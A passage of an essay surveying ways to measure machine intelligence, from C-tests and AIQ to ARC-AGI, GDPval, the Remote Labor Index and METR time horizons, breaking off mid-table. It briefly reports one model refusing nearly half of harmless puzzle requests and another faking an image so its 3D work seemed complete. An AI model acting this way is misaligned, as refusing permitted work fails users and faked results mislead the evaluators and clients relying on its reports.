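The second item alternates between two sequences. One goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g).

More than one rule can fit the same sequence of letters. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If every letter after the first appears twice, the next letter is d. The programs for these two rules are about equally long, so the designers rejected the sequence. They kept only "unquestionable" items, where every program of comparable length gives the same next letter.

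A test-taker's score is

I(π) = Σ hᵉ · (share of items of difficulty h that π gets right), summed over h = 1 to H

The designer chooses e. If e is 0, every level of difficulty counts equally, and if e is 1, level 14 counts twice as much as level 7. But under simplicity weighting, a task seven bits more complex than another counts 1/128 as much.

In preliminary trials, people attempted items with difficulties from 7 to 14. They got fewer right as the difficulty rose, and their scores correlated with their results on IQ tests. This is encouraging because the designers set the difficulties without using human results. But many IQ tests also contain letter sequences, which probably explains some of the correlation.

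The grading was slow. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. They also consider the C-test incomplete because the test-taker only predicts and never has to explore.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness designed the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) as a practical version of universal intelligence that didn't require calculating complexity. Its environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the numbers on it, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

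To make an environment, a computer picks symbols at random until it reaches the end of a program. It deletes pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left, and discards programs that can't both read and write. At each turn, the computer puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on the program's input tape. The program then runs and outputs a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The computer discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a turn, but about 90% stay within the limit. The agent plays each environment for a fixed number of turns, and its AIQ is its average reward.

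The average needs no explicit weights because any given short program turns up more often than a given longer one. If you choose each bit by tossing a coin, a particular 5-bit program has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing, and a particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance. In 1,024 draws, you would expect to see the first program 32 times and the second once. The 5-bit program therefore counts 32 times as much in a plain average, which is the ratio that simplicity weighting requires.

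In this method, every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest one. The examiner knows the length of one program for an environment, but not how complex the environment is.

Legg and Veness brought back some weights when they made the test more efficient. They sorted programs into groups by properties such as length and drew more samples from groups where the agent's results varied a lot. They weighted each group by its true probability to correct for the uneven sampling. For one agent, this sampling method cut the share of samples drawn from programs of ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

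They tested six kinds of agent, using 10,000 samples per test for all but the slowest. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents finished in this order, from worst to best:

1. An agent that acts at random. It scores zero, because half the programs reverse the sign of every reward.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has paid off after each observation.
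4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to actions taken some time before the reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI.

With fewer turns per trial, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns slowly, while the others stayed in the same order. The choice of trial length can therefore also change a ranking.

The pattern of results changed little when the alphabet had 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, when the order of reward and observation was swapped, or when more computing time was allowed. Legg and Veness point out that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, so they hadn't searched for one that gave sensible results. But they made only small changes to that machine, and several of the agents are refinements of one another, so many other weightings might well rank them in the same order. A harder trial of the machine would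 use agents with different strengths.

### People against Q-learning

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test for people, animals and machines of any speed or ability. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

The test selects environments to suit the examinee's level so that it can produce a reliable score in a short time. Each environment must react immediately and help distinguish between agents. Its expected scores must also be balanced so that results from different environments can be combined fairly. Complex environments count for more than they do in the universal intelligence measure.

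In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and others compared people with a Q-learning program on an interactive test. As Legg and Veness describe it, each environment had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and rewards and punishments moved through them along a fixed random path. The researchers measured each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with the file-compression program gzip. People did no better than the Q-learning program, which does little more than fill in a table when there are so few states.

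Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused the result, because algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns. They also note that the environments didn't come from a universal machine, so the trial wasn't a test of universal intelligence. Another possibility is that people are less general than they think, which fits Legg and Hutter's doubts about how high people would score. A sceptic could conclude that the test isn't measuring intelligence if it doesn't distinguish a person from a small table.

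Legg and Veness's explanation fits best with what people are good at, but it also raises a doubt about AIQ.

People's knowledge of language, objects and one another didn't help them in these environments, and it would help little with random BF programs. Legg and Veness tested only artificial agents, so they didn't measure how well people would do.

### Asking language models for the program

Language models can write programs, so a tester can ask for the rule behind a series instead of the next letter. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would print it. Some sequences encoded recorded speech, Wikipedia text or human DNA, mostly in pieces of 128 bytes. Others came from random programs the researchers generated.

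OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a working program for 54% of the text sequences, 50% of the DNA sequences and 45% of the generated sequences. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B did so for 6.5%, 25% and 33%. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

The percentages are also weak evidence that a model found a pattern, because a program that contains the whole sequence and prints it is always correct. In a sample of working programs, more than 95% of those for real data did this, compared with 20% of those for generated sequences. Yoran and colleagues therefore also measured length. On average, GPT-4o's working programs were between 1.3 and 1.9 times as long as the same data compressed with gzip, which shows that the model had missed some regularities.

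SuperARC, a test by Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and others, also asks language models for the pattern behind a sequence. Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, says SuperARC's main finding is that the models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of mostly binary sequences and doesn't check that each has only one reasonable continuation. Binary sequences also leave out the cultural knowledge that language models have. Printing a short sequence is the right answer if it has no pattern, so the finding shows a weakness in the models only where a shorter program exists.

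### A C-test for language models

Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the reference machine. Programs are instructions in ordinary language, and their length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns them. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024, for example, is ten bits long.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash creates each item by taking a theme, such as snooker balls, and writing a rule that involves a certain number of facts to recall and operations to perform. The same model then follows the rule several times from scratch, and the item is kept only if the results agree. Next, Gemini writes rival rules that fit the opening terms but continue differently. The pipeline lengthens the opening until every rival takes more bits than the true rule by a set margin. That margin is the fewest bits needed to add an exception to a rule, about 21 for the main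 reference machine, Qwen3-14B.

Finally, Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tries to continue the opening terms with various hints. The item's difficulty is the size of the smallest successful hint, given the opening terms, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model uses. Of 151 items, 107 had consistent rules. Of those, 71 were unquestionable, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of the 71 with or without a hint.

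One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. These are the names of the months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. Qwen3-14B failed without a hint, and with the hint "nth month" it got only four of the next 20 terms. With "Month names reversed" it got all 20. That hint contributes 39.5 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,792 tokens the model used add 10.8, for a total of 50.3 bits. Six of the twelve models that took the test solved this item on all three attempts.

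The next table shows each model's results. The last column is the difficulty, rounded to the nearest ten bits, at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

| Model | Correct answers on 71 items | Difficulty at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 140 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54% | 140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 140 |
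| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 130 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 110 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 10 |

Some of these scores depend on more than ability. Fable 5.1 at first refused 100 of 213 requests, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the strange sequences as attempts to trick it. Hernández-Orallo then used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens on 73 attempts, and these counted as failures.

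Across the 51 items, difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the models' success. The models' abilities correlated at 0.87 with Epoch AI's index, which combines many other benchmarks, for the ten models it covers. But simpler measures did nearly as well. The number of characters in the original rule correlated at −0.68 with success, and leaving out the running time changed the main result by only 0.01.

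The choice of reference machine greatly changed the measured difficulty of some items. The months puzzle had a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the whole rule. Even so, the ranking of the twelve models was nearly the same with all three machines, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. All three were trained on human text, so this agreement is less surprising than it would be between machines chosen at random.

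The test's main purpose is to grade problems that the strongest models can't yet solve. A small model can grade them because it is given the rule, while the models taking the test have to find it. One item pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers produced by multiplying, squaring, adding digits and reversing them. It has a difficulty of 303 bits, and none of the twelve models solved it in 36 attempts.

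Only ten items are above 190 bits, where the fitted curve puts GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate below one third. It solved two of them on most of its attempts, which is consistent with a true share of such items from 3% to 56%. The difficulties are also upper limits, because a hint with fewer bits may exist. For two of the ten, Qwen3-14B needed a hint that spelled out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved one of those items on 61% of attempts and the other on 78%.

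### Faults in generated tasks

Random generation produces many trivial tasks. Legg and Veness found that BF programs of fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, though each is more likely to be generated than any longer program. In C-test ONE, Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 items without any hint, including the Roman numerals and the books of the Bible. The six strongest models got 98% of answers right on items below 50 bits, so those items hardly distinguish between them.

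Long programs, by contrast, can be hard to understand. Legg and Veness found many BF environments incomprehensible by about 30 symbols, which makes it hard to check whether an agent failed because it lacked ability or because there was little to learn. Rules in English are easier to check. After the test, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 items had a simpler reading than the intended one. One began "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb" and was supposed to return to "mary", but the models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme. Removing the faulty items strengthened the correlation between difficulty and success to −0.84.

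A rule can also be short and still almost impossible to discover. Someone could build a sequence from a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input beyond recognition. The rule takes one line to state, so the item would count as easy, but the sequence's terms would reveal nothing about the rule. C-test ONE avoids this problem mainly because its reference machine can't calculate a hash.

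Systems can also learn patterns in the questions a generator produces. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, discuss a program designed to answer IQ tests by relying on the few formats that most of the questions took. New questions don't prevent this, because the formats stay the same.

Yoran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million examples from their own generator. The model wrote working programs for 92.5% of new generated sequences, about twice GPT-4o's rate, and these programs were on average little more than half the size of the files gzip produced. On real speech, text and DNA, it succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The code for C-test ONE is public, and its rules often reuse the same steps, such as alternating between lists or adding up digits. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar items, so a tester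 would need sequences from a different generator to find out whether a high score reflected more than that training.

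## Scoring how efficiently a system learns

A developer who trains a model on thousands of similar items can raise its score without making it any better at learning something new. François Chollet, then at Google, started from this problem when he proposed a different kind of measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things too. But a chess program may play just as well only because its programmers worked out how to do it.

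The measures described so far average a system's performance. Chollet's measure instead averages how efficiently the system reached that performance, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since.

### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and experience

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces for a particular task. For example, a method for training game-playing networks is a learning system, and the finished network for one game is its product. In training, the system works through examples of the task, gets feedback and revises its program. The final program then has to handle new examples without any more help from the system. Its average score on them is its skill, and each task has a pass mark, θ. The system's intelligence is

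I = average, over every task in the scope, of ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)

where the sum covers every curriculum C that gets the system to the pass mark.

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on passing. A curriculum C is one possible course of training, including the examples, the system's responses and the feedback. Its probability is p(C). Courses that end in failure add nothing to the score, so a system that passes half the time gets roughly half the credit.

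The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that passes, A the system before training, and K(S | A) the length of the shortest program that produces S when given A. Priors, P, are the share of S that the system already has at the start:

P = (K(S) − K(S | A)) / K(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing French history hardly affects a system's priors for chess.

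Experience, E, is the sum, over all training steps, of the relevant information each step offers that the system doesn't yet have, divided by K(S). If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a 100-step course, the other 90 don't count. A slow learner may need all 100 steps, in which case they all count, so E can be greater than 1.

Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of S that is still missing when we have both the untrained system and R, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples:

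GD = K(S | A, R) / K(S)

Suppose that S is 1,000 bits long and three systems all learn to pass every time. With ω and θ set to 1, their scores might be:

| | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fast learner starts with 200 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 800 from training. The slow learner starts with the same 200 but needs 1,800 bits of training because it has to see much of the material again, so it scores half as much for the same skill. The third system's developers built in 900 bits, and it needs only 100 more. Its P and E add up to 1, just like the fast learner's, but its GD can't be above 0.1 because only 100 bits were missing at the start. It therefore scores a tenth as much as the fast learner.

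K still depends on the reference machine. A difference of ten bits would change these shares by only a percentage point or two, but a reference machine with the solution built in could make them meaningless.

### When the simplest rule fails

In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. Its training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

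Legg and Hutter's measure rewards agents for preferring the simplest explanation. In Chollet's formula, however, a task counts only to the extent that the simplest program that fits the training examples falls short of solving the full task. Treated as a task, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 would add nothing to any system's score, because the simplest rule that fits it also continues it correctly. The C-test's sequences would also add nothing, because all the simplest rules for each sequence give the same continuation.

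Chollet accepts that this may seem counter-intuitive, but replies that the simplest program for past situations leaves out everything those situations didn't require, some of which may be useful later. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared for adult life. The argument is good for a changing world but weaker for puzzles, where the simplest rule that fits is often the one the puzzle's designer intended.

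### Human tasks and human knowledge

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's goal of a single scale for every possible agent. He thinks that a measure of intelligence must have a definite scope, and that tasks relevant to people are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He considers human intelligence highly specialised and doesn't rule out that something could surpass it. He takes the No Free Lunch theorem to mean that people learn some things quickly because they are born with suitable assumptions.

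A comparison between a person and a machine is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of this starting knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know from birth. The list has four parts: objects hold together and don't vanish, some things are agents with goals, small numbers can be compared and added, and space has distances, directions, insides and outsides. A test should assume only these, and nothing people have to learn, which rules out language, arrows and pictures of cats. Chollet grants that psychologists haven't settled the exact list.

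The formula still contains task weights. The evaluator chooses the scope, the pass marks and the values ω, and Chollet calls these values subjective. Suppose that system A scores 0.5 on one task and 0.1 on another before weighting, while system B scores 0.3 and 0.4. B leads 0.35 to 0.30 if both tasks have a value of 1, but A leads 0.55 to 0.50 if the first task has a value of 2. Chollet also allows a scope with infinitely many tasks, for which the evaluator would also have to specify a task distribution.

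### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second exactly, including its size and colours. The original set had 400 puzzles for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. The score is the share of evaluation puzzles solved, so each puzzle has equal weight.

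ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the tests, reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. When the third version came out in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its puzzles are more complex and have "greater generalization difficulty". The phrase comes from Chollet's formula, but it can't refer to a calculated value, since nobody can compute K.

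Competition entries run under strict limits on computing power, so for a while they scored lower than the largest models. According to ARC Prize, the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 each. A year later, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version consists of small video games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each step. It has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means completing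 every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The best verified score on the leaderboard games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for that model, depending on the harness, or scaffold. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In this table, the December results for the newer models come from Faisal, and the September figures and costs come from ARC Prize.

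| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard test cost less when GPT-6 Astra did more thinking per move, because it then needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls to the model. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and the test cost $48,090.

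In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well when its harness let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's later result. But on the same standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored over 30 points more than Gemini 4 Argon, so the model matters too. Chollet's definition treats the way a system updates its memory as part of the system, so Astra with a provider adapter is a different system from Astra with the standard harness. Either score may be the right one to report, depending on which system a reader plans to use.

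Scores on the public games need to be interpreted with more care. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached 95.35% on them with GPT-5.6 Sol by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them. By the end of that month, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a different system at 100%, at a cost of $2,986. Anyone can study these games while designing a harness, and whatever a designer learns from them and builds into it counts as part of the system's priors. ARC Prize reports that one prizewinner in the ARC-AGI-3 competition found results on the public games to be a poor guide to scores on the competition's leaderboard.

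### Does the formula do any work in the test?

Hernández-Orallo says that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test". People design most of the puzzles by hand and judge their difficulty by how well other people solve them. Several versions have saturated, which forced a complete redesign. The criticism of the scoring is correct for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, because two systems that solve the same puzzles get the same score even if one practised on ten million similar puzzles and the other on none.

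Chollet had partly answered this in 2019. He offers the formula as a guide for research, suggests that developers could aim for a computable approximation of it, and concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. Instead, he proposes controlling knowledge and experience through the design of the test. He recommends that evaluators compare only systems with similar priors, hide the evaluation tasks from both the systems and their developers, and avoid tasks for which someone can generate unlimited practice material. He also recommends that they measure generalization difficulty if they can, and otherwise describe it.

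So the theory influenced which puzzles went into ARC and what test-takers see, although it isn't used to calculate the score. As long as the hidden puzzles stay hidden, a system can't have memorised their answers, but they don't control for the rest of its training. Chollet's own rule is that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Applied strictly, this would exclude every large language model, since they all learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they see a puzzle.

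A high score after heavy training therefore shows that a system can solve new puzzles of this kind, but not how intelligent it is by Chollet's definition, because P is unknown and may be large.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the formula because counting actions is a rough way to measure experience. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it learns these games quickly from its starting point. But in the example with three systems, the well-prepared one needed an eighth of the fast learner's experience and scored only a tenth as high. We can't tell from a low action count alone which of the two Astra resembles.

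ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also measures a kind of efficiency that the formula leaves out. It plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources. Chollet mentions computing cost, time and energy only as possible additions to his definition. A low cost per task isn't evidence of low priors, because a model can be cheap to run after very expensive training.

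The foundation says the tests measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, and that they have to change as AI improves. It doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the ARC-AGI-3 games, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving them wouldn't mean AGI had arrived. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is only meant to be useful.

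Some lower scores are more informative about learning efficiency. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network trained only on ARC's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44% of the public evaluation set. The same method scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC unsolved as a test of learning from little data, excluding language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic training data or built-in human knowledge.

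## Weighting tasks by human work and human abilities

Chollet's formula leaves the choice of tasks and their weights to the evaluator. Other researchers have tried to base those choices on evidence about human work and abilities, such as wage statistics, freelance contracts, working hours and the abilities that psychologists test.

A general formula for doing this came from Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. Goertzel started from Legg and Hutter's measure but replaced simplicity weighting with weights for the environments and goals that an agent actually meets. *Pragmatic general intelligence*, as *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates it, is

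Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T), summed over every environment μ, goal g and period T

Here ν is the weight of the environment and γ is the weight of the goal within it. V is the average reward the agent earns for pursuing that goal over the period T. The term τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. If a delivery robot spends 80% of its time in a hospital, and half its goals there are to fetch medicine, that goal has a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, far more than simplicity weighting would give it.

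Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version, which divides each result by the resources the agent used. He measured breadth separately, as the entropy of the agent's results, or how evenly they are spread across goals. An agent that does equally well on four equally weighted goals has a breadth of 2 bits, even if it does all four badly, while an agent that can pursue only one has a breadth of zero.

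The formula doesn't supply ν or γ, so someone still has to find out what agents do all day.

### Sampling paid work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used US economic statistics to choose the occupations for OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product, and in each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

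Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of its work that they judge at least as good. On a public subset of 220 tasks, the best model tested for the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

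GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but not to weight them. Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each has a weight of 1/44, or 2.3%, however many people work in it. An occupation with 59% digital tasks is left out, so its weight is zero. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate each task's dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, but the headline score doesn't use these values.

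In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from work that freelancers had sold. They took the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and removed those that didn't suit a standard test, such as local photography, which requires physical labour, and search engine optimisation, where results take time to appear. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some from elsewhere. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories and include game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

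Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass, so every project counts equally. A second measure, dollars earned, weights projects by price. The projects are worth $143,991 in total, so a $10,000 project counts for about 7% of the dollar total but 0.4% of the automation rate.

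The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the model of that name in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better scaffolds probably account for some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the index, now has a second agent criticise each piece of work before the first submits it, and found that this improves results.

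The performance rule also matters here. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

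In October 2025, the best scores on two samples of paid computer work were 47.6% for GDPval and 2.5% for the projects collected by Mazeika and colleagues, even though both tests compare AI with professionals. Some of the gap comes from the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas their own projects include a lot of design, audio and video. GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs in the request. A reader who saw only the GDPval score would have thought AI could do much more remote work than a reader who saw only the other score.

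Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, rather than suddenly on a few. But they included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so this finding may not hold for work such as animation.

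Epoch AI took its tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models earned 65% of the points on the marking schemes. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two findings are compatible, since a report can have two thirds of the required features and still be unusable. These tasks represent only one small organisation, but they are perhaps the closest to what Goertzel had in mind, because they come from a place where an agent might work.

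### Wages, hours or number of tasks

Suppose two systems attempt tasks from three occupations, with these invented figures:

| | Hours worked per week | Hourly wage | Tasks in the benchmark | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 60 million | $20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Software | 25 million | $48 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Law | 15 million | $80 | 50 | 20% | 60% |
| Score weighted by hours | | | | 66% | 54% |
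| Score weighted by wages | | | | 53% | 57% |
| Score weighted by tasks | | | | 44% | 58% |

Weighting by hours gives customer service 60% of the total, so A wins easily. Workers in each occupation earn a total of $1.2 billion a week, so weighting by total wages gives each occupation a third, and B wins. Weighting every task equally gives law half the total because half the collected tasks happen to be legal ones, and B wins by a larger margin.

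Hours are the better weights for estimating how much working time a system could take over, while wages suit an employer interested in the pay bill. But wages also reflect how scarce a skill is, and AI can change them. If competition from AI halved customer service pay to $10 an hour, that occupation's share of wages would fall to 20%. System A's wage-weighted score would then drop from 53% to 48%, even though it did the same work.

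### Human working time as difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses working time to order tasks by difficulty. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve to each model's results. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

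P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because P is 1/2 when t equals h. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks.

Human time is only a rough guide to what a model finds hard. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore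 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside software, the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for models can disappear. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but took only minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours.

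A time horizon depends on the choice of tasks, even though it isn't a weighted average. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. These changes were mostly within the margins of error, and some were random noise. But METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It says the exercise showed how important it is to define the task distribution.

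By May 2026 that suite was no longer hard enough for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

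METR's contractors came to each task without any background, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a week of anyone's job.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Psychologists have long tried to describe what people can do without listing their jobs. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. The ten abilities each count for 10%. This table gives the points that two models earned for each:

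| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
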